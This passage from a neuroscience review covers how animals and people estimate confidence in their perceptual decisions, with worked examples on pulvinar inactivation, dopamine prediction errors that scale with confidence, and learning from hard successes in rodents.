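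The remaining possibility is a low appetite for risk. A cautious monkey might switch to the sure bet at a confidence of 0.9 rather than 0.8. But caution alone doesn't identify the trials on which the monkey would have been wrong, so a monkey that opted out only from caution would show no gain in accuracy. A gain is therefore evidence that more than caution determines which trials a monkey declines. Caution could still change how many it declines, which is a problem for experiments whose main result is the number of opt-outs.

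### Silencing the pulvinar

In one such experiment, described in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura and colleagues (2013) recorded from the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus, while monkeys sorted visual stimuli into categories. Most responses did not depend on what the monkey perceived. When the researchers added an "escape" option with a smaller reward, responses were weaker on trials where the monkey escaped. According to the review *Cerebral hierarchies*, about 30% of pulvinar neurons behaved this way, and their weaker firing predicted an escape even between equally clear stimuli.

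Komura and colleagues then silenced the pulvinar with muscimol, the drug that Lak and colleagues used in rats. The monkeys chose the escape option more often but categorized as accurately as before. This showed that opting out depends on pulvinar activity, which recordings alone could not have shown. The unchanged accuracy is also evidence against a general loss of vision or attention, which should have made the monkeys worse at categorizing.

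A drug could change whether a monkey opts out without changing its choice if it altered the monkey's estimate of its own sensory noise. *Cerebral hierarchies* proposes that the pulvinar encodes the expected precision of sensory signals, meaning how far the brain should trust them. In the signal detection formula, this corresponds to the monkey's estimate of σ, the noise in its readings. The choice depends only on which side of the boundary the reading falls, so a wrong estimate of σ doesn't affect it. Confidence depends on the reading's distance from the boundary divided by the estimated σ. Suppose the monkey answers when its confidence is above 0.8 and otherwise opts out. If its estimate of σ is correct, a reading one σ from the boundary gives a confidence of 0.84, and it answers. If it comes to believe that σ is 50% larger, the same reading gives 0.75, and it opts out.

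A monkey that had simply become more cautious would behave much the same way, and so would one that overestimated the noise in its perception. Either monkey would make the same choices, escape more often, and be more accurate on the trials it still answered, because it would be more selective. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could offer a gamble that requires no perceptual judgment, such as a picture that the monkey has learned brings a reward 80% of the time. If silencing the pulvinar made monkeys avoid this gamble too, the drug would have changed their attitude to risk and not their confidence.

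The location of the escape target may also matter. *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making* (2013) reports that when two targets offered equal rewards, monkeys with one side of the pulvinar silenced strongly preferred targets on the same side as the injection, though a large reward on the other side could overcome this preference. An escape target on the favored side might therefore attract a monkey that was no less confident. Unchanged accuracy only partly rules this out, because a bias towards one side should disturb categorization only if the monkey reports its categories by choosing between sides. Komura and colleagues' experiment is still better causal evidence than any recording. It shows that opting out depends on the pulvinar and that categorizing, at least in this task, does not, but it is less clear that the drug changed confidence.

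### Confidence in place of feedback

A monkey that answers in the sure-bet task finds out almost immediately whether it was right, but in longer tasks the result may come only after several decisions that build on each other. The review *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* describes confidence in such cases as a proxy for feedback. It is a prediction about an earlier decision, and this prediction can inform the next one.

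van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions*, tested this in people. A participant judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and looked at the matching target. New dots then appeared there, and the participant judged whether they were moving up or down. Participants scored points only if they got both directions right, and they received no feedback in between.

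In this task, someone who doubts their left-right judgment should take less care over the up-down judgment that follows, because a trial scores only if both are correct. Suppose an extra second of looking would raise the chance of judging up or down correctly from 0.75 to 0.85. That second adds 0.095 to the chance of scoring if confidence in the left-right judgment is 0.95, but only 0.055 if it is 0.55. If a second of time and effort is worth 0.07 of a score, the confident person should keep looking and the doubtful one should answer.

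The three participants whose data the researchers analyzed behaved this way. After a wrong left-right judgment, they were faster and less accurate on the up-down judgment, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

Van den Berg and colleagues had good evidence that drifting attention did not fully explain this pattern, although a participant who is careless for a few seconds could hurry both judgments. The strength of the left-right motion, which varied at random, also affected the speed and accuracy of the up-down judgment. On some trials participants made only an up-down judgment, so there was no earlier mistake to consider. They took longest on these trials, about as long as after the strongest left-right motion. If drifting attention were responsible, these times should have fallen between those that followed right and wrong judgments. The effect also did not carry over from one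 trial to the next, where an earlier mistake no longer mattered.

The researchers then asked what had changed in the decision process. In their model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a bound and then answers, so a higher bound makes decisions slower and more accurate. In the best of six models, the bound on the up-down judgment rose in proportion to confidence in the left-right judgment. This model did better than models in which confidence changed how efficiently people took in evidence. The statistical support was very strong for two participants and weaker for the third.

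The measure of confidence is the weakest part of this study. The researchers estimated confidence from ratings that the same person gave on similar trials with a single judgment, because asking for a rating between the two judgments might have disturbed the sequence. On trials where they could check, these estimates accounted for 46% to 68% of the variation in the ratings. Estimated confidence explained the change in the bound better than motion strength did in two participants, and slightly worse in the one whose ratings were hardest to predict.

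van den Berg and colleagues argue that even a tie would not have mattered much. A person who slowed down after strong motion would be doing so because strong motion made success likely, and would in effect be inferring confidence. That is fair up to a point. Someone could also have picked up the habit of matching effort to how clear the last display looked, but a habit of that kind should carry over from one trial to the next, and this effect did not.

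Confidence can also be about a hidden state of the world. In *Neural mechanisms of confidence propagation in hierarchical partially observable decision-making*, 24 people played a version of twenty-one with an extra deck of cards. They inferred from earlier rounds which of two types of deck was in play, rated their confidence in that inference, and then decided whether to draw. Their inferences were more often right when their confidence was higher, so their confidence would have been useful in deciding whether to draw, though this alone does not show that they used it.

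### A mistake or a new rule

In other tasks, the animal gets feedback, but the feedback is ambiguous. Suppose an animal has learned to look left for short intervals and right for long ones. It judges an interval to be short, looks left, and gets no reward. It may have misjudged the interval, or the experimenter may have swapped the two responses. The animal should react differently in each case, and its confidence helps it tell them apart.

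Let C be the animal's confidence that it chose correctly under the old rule. If the rule still holds, the animal goes unrewarded only when it misread the stimulus, which has a probability of 1 − C. If the responses have swapped, it goes unrewarded when it read the stimulus *correctly*, which has a probability of C. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a new rule after no reward = odds beforehand × C / (1 − C)

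For a choice made with 95% confidence, the last factor is 19. For one made with 55% confidence, it is 1.2.

Lab Manager's *How We Make Complex Decisions* describes a task of this kind that Sarafyazd and Jazayeri (2019) used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Animals judged whether the time between two flashes was shorter or longer than 850 milliseconds and answered with one of two eye movements. The rule linking intervals to movements switched without warning after 10 to 28 trials. If we assume a 1 in 19 chance of a switch on any trial, one unrewarded choice made with 95% confidence raises the probability of a new rule from 5% to 51%. An unrewarded choice made with 55% confidence raises it only to 6%.

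An animal that ignored its confidence would treat all failures alike. If it was right 75% of the time, a single failure would triple the odds that the rule had changed, bringing the probability to 14%. The animal would change strategy too slowly after failing on an easy interval and too quickly after failing on a hard one.

Each failure multiplies the odds that the rule has changed, so two in a row at 80% confidence multiply them by 16, nearly as much as the factor of 19 from one failure at 95%. At 55% confidence, it would take about fifteen failures to match that one. A reward after a choice made with 95% confidence divides the odds by the same factor of 19. These figures assume that correct choices are always rewarded. If the experimenter withheld 15% of those rewards, a failure at 95% confidence would multiply the odds by only 5, because it could also be bad luck.

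Purcell and Kiani (2016), in *Hierarchical decision processes that operate over distinct timescales*, studied this problem by having subjects judge moving dots while the correct response sometimes switched without notice. The subjects treated an unrewarded choice as evidence of a switch, and gave it more weight when they had more reason to think they had judged the dots correctly. They accumulated this evidence over trials and changed strategy when it reached a threshold. Judging the dots involves a similar process, but it takes about a second rather than several trials.

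Sarafyazd and Jazayeri found that activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys reflected the evidence for a switch. By disturbing activity in these regions, they showed that the anterior cingulate was directly involved in inferring that the rule had changed. This fits with findings in rats, where silencing the anterior cingulate weakened the link between waiting and accuracy.

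The objection about hard stimuli applies here as well. An animal could learn that failing on an easy interval usually means the rule has changed, and that failing on a hard one usually doesn't, without judging how well it had read the interval on that trial. Behavior that varies with difficulty therefore doesn't show that the animal is using confidence. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare failures on the same interval and check whether the animal changes strategy sooner when an independent measure, such as a bet placed before the outcome, indicates that it was sure.

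### The same neurons for two behaviors

Waiting and changing strategy could depend on separate estimates of confidence. Masset and colleagues tested whether single neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex predict both behaviors. Their rats made some choices by smell and others by sound, then waited for the reward. Individual neurons' firing reflected confidence in both kinds of choice. A cell that responded only to ambiguity in an odor mixture would be unlikely to do the same for sounds, so this result suggests that the neurons signal something about the decision rather than the stimulus.

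The activity of these neurons predicted how much time the rat would invest on the current trial and how it would update its choice strategy on later trials. By those later trials, the wait is over and the rat has moved on to a new stimulus, so the link to strategy is hard to explain as a by-product of waiting, such as preparation to stay at the port. Christensen, Ott and colleagues (2022) examined generality further in *Rats employ a task general strategy to report calibrated confidence during learning* by comparing rats that were learning new associations with a model that calculates calibrated confidence.

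The firing of these neurons predicts both waiting and later choices, but it may not contribute to either. An alert rat might read the stimulus well, wait patiently and respond sensibly to the outcome, so a neuron that fired according to alertness would predict both behaviors without influencing them. Comparing trials with the same stimulus doesn't remove this problem, because alertness varies between those trials too. Lak and colleagues found that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakens the link between confidence and waiting, but their experiment did not target these cells specifically or test later choices. A direct test would change the firing of the confidence neurons alone, after the rat has chosen and before it knows the outcome. If those neurons supply the confidence that both behaviors use, making them signal higher confidence should lengthen the current wait and change what the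 rat does on the next trial.

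## How confidence enters dopamine prediction errors

Confidence can change later choices only if it affects what an animal learns from an outcome. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in midbrain dopamine neurons. These neurons release dopamine in many regions, especially the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning and action. They become more active when a reward is better than the animal predicted and usually less active when it is worse, so their activity resembles a reward prediction error.

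In most early experiments on dopamine, the cues were easy to recognize, so an animal could predict a reward from past experience alone. When a cue is ambiguous, a good prediction also depends on how likely the animal is to have identified it correctly.

### Confidence multiplied by value

Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, added this estimate to a standard model of learning from reward. Suppose an animal has to report whether a faint pattern is on the left or the right. From what it sees, it estimates the probabilities p_L and p_R that each answer is correct. It has also learned the values V_L and V_R of the rewards for correct answers on each side. The predicted values of the two choices are

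Q_L = p_L V_L and Q_R = p_R V_R

The animal chooses the side with the larger Q. Its confidence p is the probability that this side is correct, and the predicted value of its choice is Q = pV. When it receives a reward r, which is zero after a wrong answer, the prediction error is

δ = r − Q

and the animal updates the value of the side it chose:

V ← V + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the value. Suppose V is 1, a reward is worth 1 and α is 0.2.

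| Confidence | Outcome | Prediction error δ | New value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | reward | +0.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.55 | reward | +0.45 | 1.09 |
| 0.95 | no reward | −0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.55 | no reward | −0.55 | 0.89 |

The animal learns nine times as much from the same reward after the doubtful choice as after the sure one, because it expected the reward less. A missing reward lowers the value more when the animal was sure.

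These updates cancel out if confidence matches accuracy. At a confidence of 0.95, the animal gets 19 increases of 0.01 for every decrease of 0.19. At 0.55, it gets 11 increases of 0.09 for every 9 decreases of 0.11. The learned value therefore stays close to 1 in a stable task, although it fluctuates more when choices are difficult.

The fluctuations affect the next choice only if the evidence is nearly balanced. If a doubtful choice of left has just raised V_L to 1.09 and V_R is still 1, the animal will choose left whenever p_L is above 0.478. After a sure success, it will do so only when p_L is above 0.498. A pattern that gives a p_L of 0.49 would therefore lead the animal to choose left after the doubtful choice and right after the sure success.

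As with waiting times, showing that confidence enters the prediction requires showing that dopamine activity before the outcome differs between right and wrong choices about the same stimulus.

### Monkeys and moving dots

Lak, Nomoto and colleagues looked for this difference by reanalyzing recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that had judged the direction of moving dots. Adam Kepecs, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that it had been unclear whether dopamine neurons took perceptual ambiguity into account.

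*Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions*, a review by Liebana, Fritsche and Lak (2024), reports that dopamine neurons fired more for stronger motion while the monkeys watched the dots, but less for stronger motion when the reward arrived. The model predicts this reversal because a reward after strong motion is less surprising. The neurons' responses before the outcome also predicted whether the monkey was right on a particular trial, so they reflected more than the average reward for each stimulus.

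When the researchers varied the size of the reward, the neurons' activity reflected both the size and the monkey's confidence of getting it. This fits a prediction made by multiplying the two. But individual neurons may not multiply them, since Liebana and colleagues describe some cells in this task as encoding uncertainty about the decision and others expected reward size.

Other recordings gave similar results. *The dopamine signal in decision-making tasks with stimulus and timing uncertainty* (Sarno, de Lafuente and colleagues, 2014) reports that when monkeys had to detect a faint vibration, their dopamine response to the cue to answer was correlated with their uncertainty. *Human substantia nigra neurons encode decision outcome* (McGovern, Chan and colleagues, 2015) reports that in patients with Parkinson's disease, uncertainty about how to categorize a sound affected neurons in the substantia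 nigra, another midbrain area with dopamine cells.

In the moving-dots task, the dopamine signal appeared before the monkey started to respond, so Lak and colleagues suggested that dopamine might influence the choice in progress as well as later learning. They did not test this, which would have required changing dopamine activity during the task.

### A task that separates confidence from reward

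Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020) did this in mice, in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*. With its head fixed in place, a mouse saw a striped patch on a screen to its left or right and turned a small wheel with its forepaws to report the side. The contrast of the patch varied at random from trial to trial, which varied the mouse's confidence. A wrong answer brought two seconds of noise. A correct answer brought 2.4 microliters of water on one side and 1.2 on the other, and the side with the larger reward switched without warning every 50 to 350 trials.

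Unlike the odor task, this one can distinguish confidence from predicted value. If the smaller drop is worth 1 to the mouse and the larger drop is worth 2, the mouse should choose the side with the larger drop whenever that side has more than a one-third probability of being correct. At a probability of 0.4, that side has a predicted value of 0.8 and the other side 0.6, so the mouse should choose the larger drop even though that choice is probably wrong.

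The mice behaved roughly like this, following the evidence when the patch was clear and favoring the side with the larger reward when it was faint. But they were also more likely to choose the same side again after a rewarded choice about a faint patch, but not a clear one. This reduced the water they earned, because the patches came in random order and the previous trial gave no useful information about the next.

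A mouse that favoured one side for a while could produce a similar pattern, because it would choose that side both before and after a hard trial. The analysis corrected for this by subtracting the shift in the trial before each rewarded choice. The effect remained, and it also appeared when both sides gave the same reward.

The confidence model reproduced these choices, and its full version fitted best in 8 of 10 mice. The researchers compared it with a model of an ideal mouse, which could not account for the behavior. The ideal mouse knew that there were only two reward sizes and that they sometimes swapped sides. It would need to work out only whether a swap had happened, so its confidence on the last trial would not affect its next choice.

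### The same prediction in two brain areas

The researchers then looked for signals of predicted value in the medial prefrontal cortex, a frontal area with connections to and from the dopamine neurons. They recorded 1,566 neurons in six mice, and 316 of them responded to some event in the task. Most of these changed their firing around the time the mouse began to turn the wheel, before any outcome. Very few fired differently for left and right turns.

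Average activity before correct choices was higher when the patch was clearer and when the pending reward was larger. It was lower before wrong choices. The average activity of the 241 neurons with a clear response to the turn rose closely with the model's Q, which accounted for 88% of the variation. Movement vigor explained activity less well.

The researchers recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain in five mice, using a protein that glows when neurons are active and a fiber to collect the light. This signal is slow, so they made the mice wait for a tone before responding, which separated the dopamine responses to the patch and the water. When the patch appeared, dopamine activity also followed Q. Activity was higher when the pending reward was larger and, before correct choices, when the patch was clearer.

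Dopamine activity tracked the prediction error once the water arrived. A larger drop produced a larger response, and a drop of the same size produced a larger response if the patch had been faint, even though the patch was no longer on the screen. The mouse was also more likely to repeat a choice if a large dopamine response had followed it.

These recordings meet most of the requirements for a prediction that includes confidence. The evidence is less clear for wrong choices. If both sides are worth the same, the model predicts that confidence in wrong choices falls as the patches get clearer, as in the rats' waiting times. But prefrontal activity before wrong choices did not change significantly with contrast. The difference in activity between right and wrong choices is therefore the stronger evidence.

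### Changing the signals before and after the outcome

Lak and colleagues suppressed prefrontal activity on a random 40% of trials, using light to activate inhibitory neurons there for 450 milliseconds from the moment the patch appeared. This had no detectable effect on the choice in progress. The model predicts this result because, in the model, the mouse computes the predicted value of its choice only after choosing.

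When the researchers suppressed prefrontal activity in whole blocks of trials, the mice favored the side with the larger reward more strongly than usual and adapted faster when the reward sizes switched. Their sensitivity to the patches and their reaction times did not change. Suppressing the same area when the outcome arrived did not affect their choices.

In the model, silencing part of the brain strengthens learning from rewards if it lowers the predicted value, Q. Suppose it lowers Q by 0.2. A reward after a choice made with 95% confidence then produces an error of 0.25 instead of 0.05. The mouse responds to the expected reward as if it were a surprise, and the value of that side goes up by 0.05 instead of 0.01.

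The researchers also activated dopamine neurons directly when the patch appeared. This did not change the mice's choices or how strongly they favored the side with the larger reward. Starting the activation 0.4 seconds before the patch also made no difference in a version of the task with equal rewards.

The same neurons' activity at the outcome did affect learning. The researchers made the two rewards equal and delivered light along with the water for correct choices on one side. Activating dopamine neurons made the mice favor that side in later choices, and suppressing them made the mice avoid it. The shift developed over about eight trials, and in another experiment, activating the neurons on a single trial influenced later choices.

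The extra dopamine affected choices as extra water would. Suppose a correct left choice earns a drop worth 1, and activation adds 0.5 to the prediction error each time. The value of left then settles at 1.5, so the mouse should choose left when p_L is above 0.4 instead of 0.5. It should still choose right when the patch is clearly on the right, because the predicted value of left is then low. As predicted, the mice changed their choices mainly when the evidence was weak.

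So predicted value was present in two places before the outcome, but changing activity at that time affected learning in only one of them. An experimenter with only recordings could have decoded predicted value from both and would have had little reason to expect this difference.

### Why the early dopamine signal had no effect

The researchers propose that the rest of the brain treats prefrontal activity as a predicted value and dopamine activity as a prediction error, even when both follow the same variable. In their model, a mouse begins each trial expecting the average of the two learned values, which is 1.5 if the values are 2 and 1. Choosing the higher-value side with a confidence of 0.95 raises this expectation to 1.9, an error of +0.4. With a confidence of 0.55, the expectation falls to 1.1, an error of −0.4. The starting expectation doesn't depend on the patch, so this early error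 rises and falls with Q.

An animal can learn from a prediction error about whatever led up to it. In this task, the mouse's actions did not affect which patch appeared, so it could learn nothing useful from an early error. The later error depends on the reward and the predicted value, which in this account comes from the prefrontal cortex. The researchers suggest that early dopamine might affect learning in a task where the animal's earlier decision makes the stimulus appear.

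This explanation fits the results, but the early results for dopamine come from activating neurons, while those for the prefrontal cortex come from suppressing them. Adding an artificial burst to a normal response may have no effect even if removing the response would. The researchers also delivered the light-sensitive proteins to only one side of the brain, so the other side could have supported normal choices.

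The researchers acknowledge other limits. The inhibitory neurons they activated in the prefrontal cortex may also connect to the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, and silence it too. They think this is unlikely because those connections drive avoidance, which they did not see. The light pulses, at 25 per second, could also have set up an artificial rhythm in the cortex. The medial prefrontal cortex may also be part of a larger network that computes predicted value.

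The prefrontal experiment is good evidence that learning uses a prediction from this area, but weaker evidence that the area supplies the part of the prediction that depends on confidence. To fit the result, the researchers subtracted the same constant from Q on every trial, which makes all prediction errors more positive but leaves the differences between them unchanged. In the worked example, the error after a doubtful success would still exceed the error after a sure one by 0.40. If the area does supply the part that depends on confidence, suppressing it completely should make the mice learn equally from easy and hard successes.

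The lack of an early dopamine effect does not hold for every pathway. Liebana and colleagues contrast it with an experiment on dopamine fibers that run to the posterior striatum, where manipulation during the stimulus influenced mice's decisions about sounds. Dopamine responses also vary across the striatum. In one visual task, fibers in the dorsomedial striatum responded only to stimuli on the opposite side of the body, while those in the ventral striatum responded to stimuli on both sides. The midbrain experiment may have missed an effect specific to one of these pathways.

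### Confidence or a change in expected reward

Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, question whether a correlation between dopamine and confidence means that dopamine neurons encode confidence. They recorded from dopamine fibers in one of three parts of the striatum in each of 22 mice. The mice sorted odor mixtures by choosing between two water ports, one of which gave larger drops on average. A mouse had to stay in the odor port for a second, then wait another second at the water port it chose. These delays let the researchers separate activity before the mouse committed to a choice from activity afterward.

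After the mice had committed to a choice, dopamine activity looked like confidence multiplied by reward size. It was higher when the odor supported the choice and lower when the odor contradicted it. This pattern was incomplete before the mice moved. Activity rose with the strength of the evidence when they were about to choose the port with the larger reward, but showed no clear relationship to the evidence when they were about to choose the other port. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this difference because they concentrated on choices of the side with the larger reward.

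They explain both patterns with the temporal difference error, which is the change in expected future reward from one moment to the next, plus any reward that arrives. Suppose an odor gives the left port a 0.8 chance of being correct, and both ports pay 1. The mouse usually follows this evidence, but goes right 10% of the time, by mistake or to explore. Before it commits, its expected reward is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

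If the mouse enters the left port, its expectation rises to 0.80, a prediction error of +0.06. If it enters the right port, its expectation falls to 0.20, an error of −0.54. Dopamine activity would therefore dip just after the mouse committed to a probable mistake, before it learned the outcome. If the mouse always followed the evidence, its expectation would be 0.80 both before and after it entered the left port, so there would be no error. The researchers could reproduce the recordings only when they allowed for some randomness in the mouse's choices.

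In their model, the animal can learn from experience how much reward tends to follow each combination of perceived odor and choice, so it does not need to monitor its own decisions. The model worked about as well with four categories of perceived odor as with sixty. The researchers conclude that dopamine activity that correlates with confidence is not evidence of self-monitoring or of an explicit belief about the stimulus.

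This argument is persuasive about self-monitoring but is less of a challenge to the claim that the prediction includes decision confidence. In the researchers' own account, once the mouse has committed to a choice, its expected reward equals the reward's size multiplied by the probability that the choice is correct. As with waiting times, an animal that learned this probability by association would still be using it. In the confidence model, dopamine is also a prediction error throughout. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how the animal arrives at the probability and how early dopamine reflects it.

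Stimulus strength alone does not explain either study's results well, because activity differed between right and wrong choices about the same stimulus. A slowly changing state such as alertness is again a better candidate explanation. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* makes it more plausible, linking dopamine to slow changes in performance in recordings from two monkeys. But an overall increase in dopamine would not explain why responses to the same reward are smaller after easy choices.

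The two groups also disagree about behavior. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that a single rewarded trial had no significant effect on the next choice, after either easy or hard odors. They suggest that the earlier mouse study mistook a lasting preference for one side for learning, because it looked only at choices after each rewarded trial. Lak and colleagues corrected for earlier choices when they compared hard and easy successes, so the criticism doesn't seem to apply to that result. The mice also had different reasons to learn in the two tasks, because the better-rewarded port stayed the same for the rest of a session in the odor task, while the better-rewarded side kept switching in the visual task.

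Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also found that dopamine activity in the ventral and dorsomedial striatum fell when a reward was smaller than expected or failed to arrive. Activity in the dorsolateral striatum, which other work links to habits, did not fall. This complicates the model, because confidence could still affect how much is learned from successes there, but a confident failure would not produce a large negative error.

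### Belief when there is nothing to see

Other experiments test whether dopamine depends on what an animal believes about its situation. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) studied prediction errors in mice that had only ambiguous information about which state of the task they were in. The errors reflected the probabilities of the possible states, and the size of the errors predicted changes in behavior. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) discusses more recent work by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, who manipulated the relationship between cues and rewards and again found errors that depended on belief. These studies support the idea that dopamine predictions use inferred probabilities, but the probabilities are about the state of the task, not about whether a choice was correct.

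In *Dopamine Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Reflect Confidence in Detecting the Occurrence*, published in April 2026, Wilod Versprille, McKenzie and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of 12 rats during a choice task. A light above the central port either flashed briefly or stayed off. The rat went to one food tray to report a flash and to the other to report no flash. Correct answers of either kind earned a sugar pellet.

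Dopamine stayed high before correct choices and began to fall before wrong ones. The same happened on trials with no flash, where the correct answer was that nothing had appeared, so a response to the strength of the light can't explain the difference. When the researchers added very short flashes or a distracting light, the difference before feedback shrank and the response to rewards grew, much as the model predicts for less confident choices.

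The evidence that this signal reflects confidence is indirect. The researchers assumed that faster responses were more confident, but reaction time is a weak guide to confidence in rats. The differences between fast and slow responses were also not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Feedback came as soon as the rat entered the tray, and the researchers smoothed the recordings with a one-second moving average. This mixes some activity from after the feedback into the period just before it, so part of the apparent anticipation could be a response to the outcome. The researchers did not manipulate dopamine, so the study can't show whether the early difference affected anything.

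### Dopamine as the precision of a plan

*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2014) proposes instead that dopamine encodes the precision of a person's beliefs about which policy, or plan of action, is best. This precision amounts to confidence that the chosen plan will lead to the outcomes the person wants.

In models of this kind, precision determines how firmly a person commits to the plan that looks best. Suppose two plans have scores that differ by 1, and γ is the precision. The probability of choosing the better plan is

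1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

This is 0.73 when γ is 1 and 0.95 when γ is 3. Higher precision makes behavior more consistent even if the scores do not change.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested the theory with a game that people played in a brain scanner. Players could accept a low offer or wait for a high one, at the risk of losing everything if they waited too long. The researchers concluded that activity in the dopamine-rich midbrain reflected the player's expected certainty of a good outcome. But the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, and certainty about a good outcome is hard to separate from an increase in expected reward.

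The confidence involved is also broader than decision confidence. A player might see the low offer clearly and still doubt that a better one will come. In the mouse task, the doubt is about whether the mouse has correctly read a patch already on the screen.

The two accounts predict different effects on the choice in progress. If dopamine sets precision, a burst at the start of a decision should make choices follow the evidence more consistently. When Lak, Okun and colleagues activated dopamine neurons as the patch appeared, the mice's sensitivity to contrast didn't change. This counts against a simple version of the precision account, at least for brief bursts in well-trained mice. It doesn't rule out a slower effect on precision, or one that depends on particular pathways, such as the fibers to the posterior striatum that influenced decisions about sounds.

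## How confidence shapes learning, with and without reward

The mice in the dopamine experiments were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice when the patch had been faint. Lak, Hueske and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, looked for the same effect in six datasets from four laboratories.

### Repeating a difficult success

| Subjects | Judgment | p-value |
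|---|---|---|
| 16 rats | which odor dominates a mixture | 0.003 |
| 5 rats | which side has more clicks | 0.007 |
| 6 mice | whether a sound is mostly high or low | 0.01 |
| 12 mice | which side a striped patch is on | 0.001 |
| 23 people | which of two clouds of dots moves more coherently | below 0.05 |
| 6 rats | odors and clicks, randomly mixed | 0.008 and 0.01 |

In all six datasets, subjects were more likely to repeat a successful choice if it had been a hard one. They did this mainly when the next trial was also hard, because the clear evidence on easy trials overrode the bias. In the odor task, a hard success shifted which side the rats favored on the next trial but did not change how well they discriminated the next odor mixture.

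Most subjects had the habit, some had almost none, and a few tended to do the opposite. The habit was somewhat stronger in subjects who made fewer careless mistakes on easy trials, so poor training is an unlikely cause. Many subjects still had it after three or four months of almost daily practice.

In the mixed task, succeeding on a hard click trial biased the rats' next choice about an odor, and vice versa. If the rats had only adjusted their boundary between two odors, their choices about sounds should not have changed. The transfer fits a change in the value of going left or right, as in the model that multiplies confidence by learned value. But the bias was weaker when consecutive trials used different senses, so the rats may have adjusted their boundaries as well.

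Behavior after errors varied too much between individuals for the researchers to analyze it in depth. This leaves half of the model's prediction untested, namely that an animal should learn most from a failure after a confident choice. The analysis also sorted trials by difficulty, which is only a proxy for confidence, so a rat that had memorized how often each mixture led to water might develop the same habit.

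### Slow drifts in bias

As in the earlier mouse study, a temporary preference for one side could look like this habit. Suppose a rat goes through equally long spells of favoring left, when it chooses left on 60% of very hard trials, and favoring right, when it chooses left on 40%. If it has just chosen left on a very hard trial, there is a 60% chance that it is in a left spell, so the probability that it chooses left on the next very hard trial is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. After an easy success, the probability stays at 0.50, because the rat gets easy trials right in either kind of spell, so its choice doesn't show which kind it is in.

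Lak and colleagues made the same correction as that study by subtracting the bias on the trial before each success. In the example, the probability of choosing left on the preceding trial is also 0.52, so the difference is 0. If the reward had raised the later probability to 0.56, the difference would be 0.04.

The effect of difficulty remained after this correction. It disappeared in simulated animals that learned from reward without using confidence, even when the researchers gave them a drifting bias or a fixed tendency to repeat successes. But the correction assumes that the bias changes little over two trials. It may also remove some real learning, since a rat is more likely to choose left on a hard trial if the previous trial taught it to favor left.

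### What the habit costs and when it pays

The trials in these tasks came in random order, so the habit could only reduce rewards, as it did in the earlier mouse study. But the loss is small. Suppose both sides are worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, as in the researchers' simulations. A reward for choosing left with a confidence of 0.55 raises the value of left to 1.225. The animal then chooses left whenever the probability that left is correct is above 0.449. If that probability is 0.46, the animal gives up a 54% chance of reward for a 46% chance. It loses nothing when the probability is above 0.5 or below 0.449.

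The researchers suggest that the habit may help outside the laboratory, where events often come in runs. If the correct side stayed the same on 60% of trials, an animal that had just succeeded on the left should choose left again whenever the new evidence gave left more than a 0.4 probability. But the same threshold would apply whether the last success was easy or difficult, because either reward reveals which side was correct. Runs can therefore justify repeating a successful choice, but they don't explain why the difficulty of that choice matters.

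Their other suggestion does explain it. If the boundary between the two answers sometimes moves by a few points, the rat can learn more about its position from a success on a hard mixture than on an easy one. A reward for going left on a mixture of 80% odor A reveals almost nothing, since the rat would have received it wherever the boundary was. A reward for going left on 52% shows that the boundary is still below 52%.

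### What an ideal learner should do

Drugowitsch, Mendonça and colleagues (2019), in *Learning optimal decisions with confidence*, worked out how a learner should adjust in such a world. Their decider combines evidence from many neurons over time and has to learn how much weight to give each neuron. After each choice, it finds out which answer was correct. A close approximation to the ideal update is

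μ ← μ + [ξ / √(1 + xᵀΣx)] y Σx

Here μ is the learner's current estimate of the weights, x is the evidence from the trial adjusted for how long it took to gather, and y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. Σ is the learner's uncertainty about the weights. The factor ξ depends on the probability the learner gave to the correct answer, and is larger when that probability was low.

After a correct choice, ξ is 0.11 if the learner's confidence was 0.95 and 0.72 if it was 0.55. After a wrong choice, ξ is 2.06 at confidence 0.95 and 0.88 at 0.55. The learner should therefore change little after a confident correct choice, a moderate amount after any doubtful choice, and most after a confident mistake. The other terms slightly reduce learning after doubtful choices, but the overall pattern held in simulations.

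Over 1,000 simulated trials, this rule earned about as much as an exact Bayesian calculation. A standard alternative, which learned only from errors and always at the same rate, earned significantly less. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of confidence, because the alternative also ignored correct choices and uncertainty about the weights. A third rule, which kept ξ and left out Σ, could handle 50 inputs, but its learning rate had to suit the task.

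If the ideal weights keep changing, the learner never stops adjusting, so it tends to repeat choices that succeeded, especially hard ones, as the rodents did. Drugowitsch and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory agrees with the human data, which came from a 2017 study by Urai, Braun and Donner.

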